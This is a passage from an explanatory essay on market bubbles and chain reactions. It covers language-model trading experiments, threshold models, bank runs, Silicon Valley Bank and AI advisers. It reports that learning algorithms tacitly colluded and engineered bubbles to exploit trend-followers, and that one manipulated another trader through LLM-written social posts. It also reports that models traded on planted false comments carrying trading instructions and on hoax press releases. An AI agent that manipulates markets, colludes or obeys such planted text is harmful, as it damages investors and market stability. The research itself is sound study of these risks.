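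0.7/0.05 = 14

throughout. The instructions gave the agents this calculation and its result, and told them to be rational and maximise profit. Agents couldn't borrow or sell short. They also forecast prices for up to ten periods ahead and kept written plans.

The average price across all the markets rose above 14 and then fell back, as in the human experiments. But the models differed greatly. The table shows the typical distance between the price and 14, which is the square root of the paper's mean squared error.

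| Model | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.7 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 10.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o | 5.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.9 |
| Grok 3 | 1.8 |
| Six others, including DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B | 0.6 or less |

Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 are the same size and from the same model family, but one produced the worst bubbles and the other priced the share almost perfectly. All 14 models are now old, so the ranking itself is of little use.

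Ouyang and Sui measured two biases in the agents. When the price rose by 10% in one period, agents raised their forecast of the return over the next ten periods by roughly 4 to 6 percentage points, although they knew the share's value was constant. Agents were also 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to be net sellers when the price was above what they had paid. Ouyang and Sui interpret this as the *disposition effect*, the tendency to sell winners too early and hold on to losers.

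The evidence for the second bias is weaker. The researchers set the purchase price of the original four shares at 14, their fundamental value. An agent that had bought no more shares therefore showed a "gain" exactly when the share was overpriced, and selling an overpriced share is sensible. Allowing for the agents' own price forecasts reduced the effect to 2 to 3 points.

Both measurements also come from inside the market, so they don't cleanly isolate the biases agents have on their own. In markets where the price stayed at 14, agents had no trend to follow and no gains to take, so the models trading there can have contributed little to the estimates. The extrapolation is more credible as an individual bias because other researchers have found it in models that forecast alone.

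Mixing two models in one market, with 12 agents of each, sometimes helped. GPT-4o Mini's markets became much more accurate when DeepSeek V3 supplied half the traders. But other mixed markets were about as wrong as markets with only the worse model, and the typical error in mixed markets with Llama 3.1 was still 10.0. In Kluger and Wyatt's experiment, a third of the traders had been enough to correct the price. The ban on short selling may explain the difference. An agent that knows the share is worth 14 can sell its four shares, but then it has none left to sell. The other agents can afford to buy those shares because they start with nearly twice as much cash as their own shares are worth.

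### Changing a market through its instructions

Ouyang and Sui then added instructions to every agent's prompt that encouraged or discouraged one way of thinking at a time. They don't label the unit of the results, which appear to be average prices. If so, the average price was 17.0 without extra instructions, 22.0 when the prompt encouraged agents to ride a bubble, and 15.4 when it discouraged this. It was 14.7 when the prompt discouraged extrapolating from past prices.

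More surprisingly, encouraging loss aversion, an excessive dislike of losses, lowered the figure to 14.1, closer to fundamental value than any of the instructions meant to remove a bias brought it. Fear of losing apparently offset the agents' enthusiasm for rising prices. Removing biases one at a time could therefore make a market less accurate if the first one removed was holding the price down.

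The researchers propose that regulators require debiasing instructions in commercial trading agents. But the experiment changed every agent at once, so it can't show what would happen if only some firms complied. A firm may profit from telling its agent to follow trends if its competitors do.

The agents' written plans suggest that many recognized the price was too high. When another model scored these texts, the feature that increased most during bubbles was reasoning about buying an overpriced share to resell it. This fits the account in which informed traders join a bubble. It is weak evidence about causes, though, because agents have little reason to write about an overpriced share when the price is at or below 14.

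### Larger simulations

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that TwinMarket, a simulation with up to 1,000 language-model investors, reproduced two patterns found in real markets. Extreme price changes were more common than a bell curve would predict, and turbulent days came in clusters. Optimistic beliefs also spread between agents and created self-fulfilling bubbles. Because the agents influenced one another, their errors did not average out.

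Matching these regularities doesn't prove that the agents think like investors, since much simpler simulated traders can produce them too. *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, another simulation study that Ren and colleagues review, reports that agents with similar prompts behaved in correlated ways. This problem is more specific to AI, and it could make a market less stable. A shared prompt plays the role of the traders' common mood in De Long's equation.

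### Why some model markets stay close to fundamental value

Ouyang and Sui cite a 2025 study by Thomas Henning and colleagues in which language models priced more accurately and traded more rationally than humans. This seems to conflict with bubbles in which the price is 10 units too high.

The choice of model probably matters most. Someone who tested only DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 would conclude that AI traders are almost perfectly rational, but one who tested only GPT-4o Mini would conclude the opposite.

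A language model also has an advantage when the instructions contain everything it needs to calculate the asset's value, as they did in Hansen and Lee's trading experiment. *Ex Machina* found a similar advantage in a game about withdrawing money from a fund, where language models came closer to the theoretical solution than algorithms that learn by trial and error. The models in these asset markets may also recognise the 1988 experiment from their training data.

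Using copies of one model adds to the effect. A person who has worked out the right price can't be sure that the other traders have. In a market of 20 copies, if one agent works out the value, the others probably do too, so there is nobody to resell to at a higher price and no profit in buying above that value. When Saxena and colleagues placed stable models among trend-followers, the models lost this protection and began to follow the trend. Good results from a market of identical agents may therefore be a poor guide to how the same agents will behave in a mixed one.

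Comparisons between models and people also require the same trading rules. Many classic experiments with people used continuous trading and a declining fundamental value, both of which are harder for human traders than a single-price market and a constant value. If a study gives the models the easier rules, some of their apparent rationality comes from those rules.

### Algorithms that learn to exploit trend-followers

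Many trading programs learn from their profits instead of reasoning in words. A common method in research is *Q-learning*, in which a program keeps an estimate of how much each action earns in each situation. After every trade, it updates the estimate for the action it took. Ignoring later periods, the update is

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × latest profit

where α is the weight on new experience. The program mostly chooses the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another.

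Even one such trader can disturb a market. In a model by Banerjee and Szydlowski (2025), a Q-learner trades with rational investors. Its demand depends on past returns, and its trades affect the next returns, so prices become more volatile and partly predictable. The rational investors don't eliminate this feedback loop. They can be better off on average, because the Q-learner takes on some of the risk they want to shed.

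*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes a simulated market in which Goldstein, Winston Dou and Yan Ji placed several Q-learning speculators with information about an asset's value. Competing speculators would trade aggressively on this information, which moves the price towards the true value and reduces everyone's profit. A cartel would trade less aggressively. The algorithms often earned profits closer to a cartel's than to those of competing speculators, even though they didn't communicate.

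The algorithms colluded for two reasons. When prices contained little random noise, an algorithm that traded too aggressively moved the price visibly, and the others responded by trading aggressively too. The algorithms learned to avoid this punishment. When prices were very noisy, they colluded because of a bias in how they learned, which Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity". At moderate levels of noise, neither mechanism worked well and the collusion disappeared.

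A simple example reproduces the learning bias. Suppose aggressive trading earns 5 on average and cautious trading earns 3, and a program has estimated both correctly and gives each new result a weight of α = 0.1. One unlucky aggressive trade loses 100, which lowers its estimate for aggressive trading to 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5.5. The program now favors cautious trading and rarely tries the aggressive strategy again, so it may never correct the estimate. After an unusually good result, the program would repeat the action, earn lower profits and correct its estimate. Luck therefore pushes all the programs towards caution. This shared bias raises their profits but makes prices less informative.

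Later work by the same researchers studies bubbles and adds a planning module, which lets an algorithm predict how its current trades will change the market later. The other participants include trend-followers, who buy after the price has risen, and arbitrageurs with limited funds.

Suppose that an asset is worth 100, that each share bought raises its price by 0.4, and that each share sold lowers it by the same amount.

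| Step | Price moves | Average price paid or received |
|---|---|---|
| Speculators buy 10 shares | 100 to 104 | 102 |
| Trend-followers buy 20 shares | 104 to 112 | 108 |
| Speculators sell 10 shares | 112 to 108 | 110 |
| Trend-followers sell 20 shares | 108 to 100 | 104 |

The speculators make 80 and the trend-followers lose 80. Speculators trying to correct the price would have sold as soon as it passed 100. These speculators earn more by starting the rise themselves, because the trend-followers' bias makes the speculators' purchases profitable.

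Several speculators can make more by cooperating than one can alone, but *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) identifies two obstacles to cooperation. Once a large bubble exists, each speculator gains by selling before the others. And if no large bubble forms, the others can do little to punish whoever spoiled the plan. In simulations, the planning algorithms overcame both obstacles without communicating, by making their trades depend on whether prices had crossed certain thresholds. When trend-following was strong, they settled on strategies that created and exploited bubbles, including negative ones, in which they first pushed the price too low.

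De Long and colleagues showed in 1990 that rational speculators could profit by buying ahead of trend-followers. Dou and Goldstein show that learning algorithms can find this strategy and coordinate on it by themselves. This is a problem for regulators, who normally look for communication or intent as evidence of collusion.

Goldstein argues that experiments on algorithms carry over to real markets more easily than experiments on people, because being in a laboratory doesn't itself change how an algorithm behaves. But whether the results carry over still depends mainly on how closely the simulated market resembles a real one. In a real market, trend-followers who keep losing money might change their strategy or run out of funds, and the algorithms could then no longer profit from them.

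But a speculator may not have to wait for trend-followers to appear. Ren and colleagues describe a simulation in which a learning algorithm controlled a language model that posted on a social feed. The algorithm learned to manipulate another trader that followed sentiment through these posts, and raised its own profit by about 50%.

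## Chain reactions: thresholds, bank runs and forced selling

Informed traders choose when to sell in a bubble, but in a crash many people sell because someone else just has, and their sales trigger more. This is an example of *contagion*, the spread of an act or a loss from agent to agent, in which each case makes the next more likely. Contagion can turn a tiny difference between two groups into a huge difference in their outcomes.

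### A crowd of a hundred

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes an imaginary crowd of 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they will join in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

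If the person with threshold 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, the person with threshold 0 still breaks a window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters, so nobody follows. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51, but the number of rioters falls from 100 to 1. Newspapers would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as respectable citizens with one troublemaker, although the crowds differ only in one person's threshold.

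In general, if a share r of the crowd is rioting now, the share rioting at the next step is F(r), the share of people whose threshold is r or lower. The riot stops growing when it reaches a point where

F(r) = r

The slope of F is the feedback gain, because it measures how many people each new rioter brings in. In the original crowd the slope is exactly 1, so a single gap ends the riot.

The same sensitivity appears when thresholds follow a bell curve. With an average threshold of 25, the riot stops at about four people if the standard deviation is 12, but spreads to almost everyone if it is 13. A crowd that is more willing to join can also produce a smaller riot than a reluctant one. If all 100 people have a threshold of 1, each would join a single rioter, but no riot starts because nobody is willing to go first.

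Real people don't follow exact thresholds. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) made the decisions slightly random, so people sometimes join a little early and rioters sometimes go home. At one of their noise levels, a person with a threshold of 2 who sees one rioter joins 45% of the time. The altered crowd contains two such people, so the riot will often continue past the gap. Individual randomness therefore made the crowd's behaviour more predictable, especially in large groups, and let eager crowds start without an instigator. The drop from 100 rioters to one depends partly on thresholds being exact. But Macy and Evtushenko agree with Granovetter that a crowd can get stuck at a level of participation that doesn't match what its members want.

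### Mild preferences and separate neighbourhoods

Granovetter adapted the idea of thresholds from the economist Thomas Schelling, who used them to study residential segregation. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), Schelling placed 35 stars and 35 zeros in random order along a line. If fewer than half of a symbol's eight nearest neighbours were of its own kind, it moved to the nearest place where at least half were.

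Only 26 of the 70 members were dissatisfied at the start. But each move changed both the neighbourhood the member left and the one it joined, which made some contented neighbours dissatisfied. When everybody was content, the line consisted of six solid blocks, and on average 81.5% of a member's neighbours were of its own kind. Thirty of the 70 had no neighbour of the other kind. A line of alternating stars and zeros would also have satisfied nearly everybody, but no member was trying to create a particular pattern.

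Schelling got similar results on a board with empty squares to move into. When both kinds wanted half of their neighbours to be like themselves, the average share of like neighbours was about 80% to 90%, depending on the order of moves. When they wanted only about a third, the share stayed below 60%, not far above the 50% of a random arrangement. The outcome changes most as the share they want rises from about 35% to 50%, because more people move and each move leaves more neighbours dissatisfied.

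Groups can separate even when nobody dislikes the other group. In one version, everybody wanted three neighbours like themselves in the eight surrounding squares and didn't care who lived in the rest. The share of like neighbours was still just over 75%.

The model doesn't prove that real segregation arises from mild preferences. Schelling left out organised discrimination and differences in income, and thought both might matter more as social concerns than the individual choices he modelled. Later work cited by Macy and Evtushenko found that the segregated pattern becomes unstable if people respond gradually to their neighbourhood's make-up instead of moving at a sharp cut-off. But the model does show that a divided city is poor evidence of how intolerant its residents are, just as a near-universal habit of speech is poor evidence of a strong individual bias. Predicting the result in either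 the square or the neighbourhood requires knowing the spread of dispositions as well as the average, and how one person's act changes the next person's situation.

### How a sound bank can fail

Schelling listed bank runs among the applications of such models, according to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*. The standard theory of runs comes from a 1983 paper by Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig. Banks let people withdraw their money at any time but lend it out for years. This is useful, since few depositors need their money on any given day, but it means no bank can repay everyone at once.

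Suppose 100 people each deposit $1, and the bank lends it all out. Each dollar lent will bring in $1.50 next year, but a bank that sells its loans today gets only 80 cents on the dollar. Depositors can take out $1 now or wait and share whatever is left next year. If w people withdraw, the bank has to sell w/0.8 of its loans, so each person who waits gets

1.5 × (100 − 1.25w)/(100 − w)

| Others who withdraw | Value of waiting | Value of withdrawing |
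|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.50 | $1 |
| 20 | $1.41 | $1 |
| 40 | $1.25 | $1 |
| 57 | $1.003 | $1 |
| 58 | $0.98 | $1 |
| 70 | $0.63 | $1 |

Every depositor has a threshold of 58. If they all expect the others to stay calm, they all wait and each gets $1.50. If they all expect a run, they all rush to the bank, which raises $80 from its loans and pays the first 80 people in the queue, leaving the other 20 with nothing. *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (Cookson, Fox and colleagues, 2024) calls these outcomes the "good" and "bad" equilibria, and says a run can be a self-fulfilling prophecy.

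Nobody in the bad equilibrium is making a mistake, because withdrawing is the right choice when 58 others are doing it. If we judge the outcome against what the loans are worth to people who wait, the bank's failure is a bias that the group creates. A false rumour can start the run, and even a depositor who knows it is false should join if enough others believe it.

Deposit insurance removes the reason to run by guaranteeing the money of those who wait. A bank could also promise to stop paying after 50 withdrawals. Those who wait would then be sure of at least $1.125 each, so nobody would gain by running. But a bank can't know in advance how many people will really need their money, so it may shut out some of them.

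### Silicon Valley Bank

The run on Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 had many of these features. The bank served technology start-ups and their investors, and most of its deposits were above the $250,000 limit on US deposit insurance. On 8 March it announced that it had sold securities and planned to raise capital. According to the Federal Reserve's review, depositors withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after. Together, these withdrawals would have been about four fifths of the bank's deposits at the end of 2022. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

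Unlike the bank in the example, Silicon Valley Bank had real problems. Rising interest rates had reduced the value of its bonds, and it had removed some of its protection against rate increases. The Federal Reserve blames managers who failed to control these risks and supervisors who were slow to act. Depositors therefore had some reason to worry, and contagion determined how quickly they withdrew their money.

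The bank's customers could alarm one another unusually easily. Cookson and colleagues describe them as concentrated in one industry and closely linked through networks of founders and venture capitalists on Twitter. Depositors therefore had correlated information, because they heard the same warnings, and faced a strategic complement, because each knew that the others were hearing them.

In *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, Cookson and colleagues compared other American banks to see whether the tweets made things worse or only reflected a run already in progress. The third of banks with the most exposure to Twitter before the run lost 6.6 percentage points more of their stock market value during it, and neither losses on their assets nor uninsured deposits explained the difference. Heavier discussion of a bank also predicted falls in its shares hour by hour, most strongly for banks that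 were already vulnerable.

These results are about share prices, not withdrawals. A bank's exposure to Twitter may also partly reflect whether its customers know one another. Fortune (2023) reported that the alarm spread through WhatsApp groups, emails and texts well before it appeared on Twitter. Public posts probably amplified the fear, but private messages may have mattered more at Silicon Valley Bank itself.

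### When a price fall forces a sale

Depositors choose to withdraw. An investor who has borrowed money may have no choice about selling.

Suppose a fund owns $100 of shares, $90 of it bought with borrowed money, and always keeps its holdings at ten times its own money. If the shares fall 1% to $99, the fund still owes $90, so its own money shrinks to $9. It can then hold only $90 of shares and has to sell $9 of them.

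If selling $9 of shares lowers the price by 0.45%, the fund makes another loss and has to sell again. Each round is 0.45 times the size of the one before, so the total fall is

1% + 0.45% + 0.20% + 0.09% + … = 1%/(1 − 0.45) = 1.8%

The feedback gain is 0.45. The fund shrinks as it sells, so the true total is nearer 1.75%. The fund loses about 17% of its own money, compared with 10% without the forced sales.

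When share prices fall 1%, a fund that keeps its holdings at L times its own money sells L − 1 dollars of shares for every $100 it holds. With no borrowing, L is 1 and the fund sells nothing. At five times its own money, it sells $4, which would cut the gain to 0.20 and the total fall to 1.25%.

The size of the loss depends on how many funds hold the same shares, as well as on how much each has borrowed. Suppose a second fund of the same kind owns the same shares. Each now sells $9 after the initial 1% fall, and together these sales lower the price by another 0.9%. By the time the selling ends, the price has fallen about 4.1% in total and each fund has lost around 35% of its own money. If the funds didn't shrink as they sold, the total fall would approach 10%, enough to bankrupt both. A manager who checked only one fund's borrowing would miss the added risk, because it comes from the other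 fund's sales.

Together, the rules push the price away from fundamental value, even though neither fund has misjudged what the shares are worth and the limit on borrowing is sensible for the lender. The depositors' separate decisions bring down a sound bank in the same way.

### August 2007

Something like this seems to have happened in the second week of August 2007 to hedge funds that pick shares by computer. These quantitative funds buy shares that their models rate highly and sell short those rated poorly, so a general rise or fall in the market should affect them little. That week, many of them suddenly made unprecedented losses.

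Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo, who wrote the main study of the episode, didn't have the funds' trading records, so they calculated what a simple strategy of the same type would have earned. The strategy bought the previous day's worst-performing shares and sold short the best. With $8 of positions for every $1 of capital, it would have lost about 5% on Tuesday 7 August and 11% on each of the next two days, then gained 24% on Friday.

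A fund that kept all its positions would therefore have lost about 7% over the four days. One that had to close them on Thursday evening would have lost about 25%, and its closing trades would have added to everyone else's losses.

Khandani and Lo argue that at least one large fund had to sell quickly, possibly to raise cash after losses in unrelated markets. Its trades lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned and raised the prices of those they had sold short. As those funds reached their own loss limits, they cut their positions too. The investors who would normally have bought the cheap shares were often the funds that were short of money, a problem known as limits to arbitrage.

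The rebound on Friday supports this account, since bad news about the companies is unlikely to have reversed in a day. But Khandani and Lo inferred the chain of events from prices and a simulated strategy, so they could not show which fund sold first or why.

The funds all got into trouble because they held the same shares, which no fund could see from its own records. They had chosen the same shares without being told to, because they had studied the same data with similar methods, much as language models do now.

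### Automated advice in a simulated market

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) uses a simulation to test whether AI advisers could set off a similar wave of selling among ordinary investors. Each client has an automated agent that forms a view, chooses among 20 shares and cash, checks the client's risk and trades. The share returns come from real data for 1990 to 2022. The agents follow fixed rules and are not language models, but Kohli set the correlation between their views to match measurements of real models.

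On those measurements, the agents' views are equivalent to those of about two independent decision-makers, however many clients the agents serve. Even if every client used a different provider, the number would rise only to 3.5.

Making the agents' views more alike, or moving them all to one provider, did not increase market-wide selling. An agent that likes one share usually buys it by selling another, so a common view mostly moves money between shares. This makes individual shares more volatile but has little effect on the market as a whole.

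Market-wide selling came instead from the automatic risk checks. Half of the agents cut their holdings when the market became more volatile, and 30% halved them after a client lost 15%. The same falling prices trigger all these rules, whatever the agents think of particular shares. Kohli found that in the worst 1% of five-day periods, the agents' own trading caused a fall of more than 0.6% when they managed 1% of the market, 1.4% when they managed 5% and 2.2% when they managed 15%.

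Speed also seems to matter. The agents caused a fall 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as the one caused by an older type of automated adviser that had the same views but reviewed each client once a month. The estimate is imprecise, though, and at a 5% market share the margin of error extends almost to no difference.

The table shows how several remedies changed the size of the fall.

| Change to the agents | Effect on market-wide selling |
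|---|---|
| Spread clients equally over ten providers | No change |
| Spread each trade over 5 days | −24% |
| Spread each trade over 10 days | −36% |
| Vary the risk rules between clients | −52% |
| Cap the agents' trading on days of heavy selling | −35% |
| Five-day trades, varied rules and the cap together | −63% |

Kohli found no measurable cost to clients from the combination. It also worked in all 14 variations of the model, with reductions of 59% to 70%.

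In Kohli's model, automatic selling does the most damage in sudden crashes. When Kohli replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market, the agents made the 2020 crash 8.6 percentage points deeper. In the slow decline of 2008, they sold early and started buying again before the bottom, so the final low was 1.5 points shallower.

The simulation leaves out investors who might buy when the agents sell, or sell ahead of them. Its results also depend on the assumption that each extra sale moves the price less than the one before, which keeps the feedback gain low and prevents runaway crashes. Kohli cites measurements of real trading to support this assumption. But nobody has large-scale data on the trades of AI advisers, so the percentages describe only the model.

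### When all the agents read the same false news

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) put real language models into a simulated market and found that similarity among them could be very dangerous, which seems at first to contradict Kohli.

They first gave seven models 64 trading situations and measured the part of each model's trades that mispricing didn't explain. This part was more similar between more capable models, but whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. The trend is only suggestive because seven models give just 21 pairs.

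Three of the models, each in a separate market, then traded a single asset alongside traders who bought and sold at random. When the models could see a roughly accurate signal of the asset's value, prices were more accurate the more of them traded. The researchers then showed every model eight comments per round, all falsely claiming that the signal was 25–30% too high. With only language models trading, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. Between 42% and 68% of trades moved the price in the right direction under the false comments, compared with all trades under neutral ones.

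The comments also included instructions to trade on the lower value, so the test partly measures whether models follow misleading text. The test was also extreme, since real news rarely all points the same way.

The result differs from Kohli's mainly because of the number of assets. In a market with one asset, a shared opinion can only push the whole market up or down. With 20 assets, it can move money from one share to another. When Kohli gave all the agents the same false bad news, the whole market fell there too, by about 1.2%, and having ten equal providers didn't help.

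Spreading clients over several providers helps when an error affects only one provider. False news lowered the market by 1.05% when it reached a provider serving 80% of the agents, and the same news lowered it by 0.19% when it reached one serving 10%. Using a variety of models gives little protection against a false story that all of them read.

Whether language models can amplify a crash also depends on how they react to prices. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) tested three recent models in a series of market situations. All three sold everything after a bad headline. When the price fell without a headline, GPT-5.6 Luna did not trade, whereas DeepSeek V4 Flash sold in 89% of cases once the price was down 6% and it was losing money. A model like Luna can start a crash by selling in response to a false report, but its selling then stops. If a model reacts to falling prices as DeepSeek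 did, its own sales and those of others can lead it to sell more, which gives a spiral its feedback gain.

The researchers also tried hoaxes that had moved real markets. One was a fake press release that wiped $2.2 billion off Emulex's market value within 16 minutes in 2000. All three models sold their whole position in every trial. People fell for it too, but they don't all read a press release in the same second, as AI agents could.

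### What regulators have seen so far

Automatic selling has set off chain reactions in real markets. By October 1987, investors had placed $60–90 billion of shares under formulas that called for selling as prices fell, which contributed to that month's crash. Ross and colleagues recall that trading algorithms helped to briefly erase nearly $1 trillion of market value in the flash crash of May 2010. But the programs in both episodes were much simpler than language models. The evidence on language-model advisers and traders comes from simulations and from tests of single models.

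Official bodies treat the danger as plausible and hard to measure. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the British financial system, warned in April 2025 that AI could lead firms to hold similar positions and act alike under stress. It also said trading models might learn to profit from stress and help cause it. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, listed correlated trading and dependence on a few suppliers among the main risks in November 2024. In October 2025 it reported that authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring these risks. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) finds similar concerns at the OECD and the Bank for International Settlements, and argues that the risk depends more on how closely agents' actions are linked than on how intelligent the agents are.

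In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who work at the Federal Reserve but write in their own names, present a mathematical model. It implies that the risk from a shared AI model doesn't shrink as the number of agents grows, and they recommend limiting dependence on any single AI model in advance. Kohli's results support this recommendation for a fault at one provider but not for market-wide selling, where changing the mix of providers made no difference.

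### Pausing the market or varying the triggers

A *circuit breaker* halts trading after prices fall sharply. This can end a spiral because nobody's sales can trigger anyone else's during the halt, and buyers get time to notice that prices are low. In the flash crash, the price of the main stock index futures contract began to recover just after an automatic five-second pause in its trading.

A pause can also make investors sell sooner. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. It closed the market on two of its first four days, and the authorities then suspended it. The closures probably happened because investors hurried to sell before the breaker locked them in, as depositors hurry to withdraw when they expect a bank to close. The bank's promise to stop at 50 withdrawals prevents a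 run only because those who wait are sure to do better than those who leave, and a stock exchange can't promise that.

Kohli's cap instead leaves the market open and limits only how much the automated agents can trade. The strictest version reduced market-wide selling by 59%, but it was in force on more than half of all days. The milder version, combined with slower trades and varied rules, took effect on only 0.7% of days. This suggests using a cap as a backup for agents that are already less synchronised.

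A pause also can't undo some harms. Nagaraj and Lee prove that monitoring and intervention can't reduce the risk of an irreversible event, such as a payment that nobody can recover. Their proof assumes that no check can catch the action before it happens, so the conclusion follows almost directly. Circuit breakers are more useful against forced selling because prices can recover afterwards, although a recovery doesn't restore a fund that has already gone bankrupt.

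Varying the triggers deals with the cause of the spiral more directly, but the triggers must differ enough. Suppose each of 100 funds sells when prices have fallen by a set amount, and each sale lowers prices by another 0.05%. If every fund's trigger is 10%, a fall of 9.9% causes no sales, but a fall of 10% makes every fund sell, which deepens the fall to 15%.

If the triggers are instead spread evenly between 0% and 20%, each further 1% fall makes five funds sell, which lowers the price by another 0.25%. The feedback gain is therefore 0.25, and an initial fall of 10% grows to 13.3%. The worst outcome is milder, but a 5% fall, which previously set off no sales, now grows to 6.7%.

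If the triggers lay between 9.5% and 10.5%, a fall across that range would make all 100 funds sell, and the gain would be 5. Once prices had fallen by 9.5%, the spiral would reach every fund, as if they all had the same trigger. In this example, the gain drops below 1 only if the triggers cover a range of more than five percentage points. The thresholds in Granovetter's crowd also varied, but they were just close enough together for each rioter to bring in one more.

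The best remedy also depends on the type of rule. When all of Kohli's agents sold in response to volatility, varying their rules reduced market-wide selling by 65%, and spreading trades over five days reduced it by 19%. When they all sold after a fixed loss, spreading the trades reduced it by 34%, but varying the rules had no clear effect. Clients' losses already reached the limit at different times because some held more shares than others.

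A firm can vary the rules for its own clients, but it can't tell whether those rules match its competitors' rules. Kohli therefore proposes that firms combine their clients' trades into one encrypted total, which a regulator could see without learning who traded. In the simulated economies, an index based on this total, public prices and an estimate of how far trades move prices explained 56% of the variation in later market-wide selling. The concentration of AI providers, which is much easier to observe, explained none of it.
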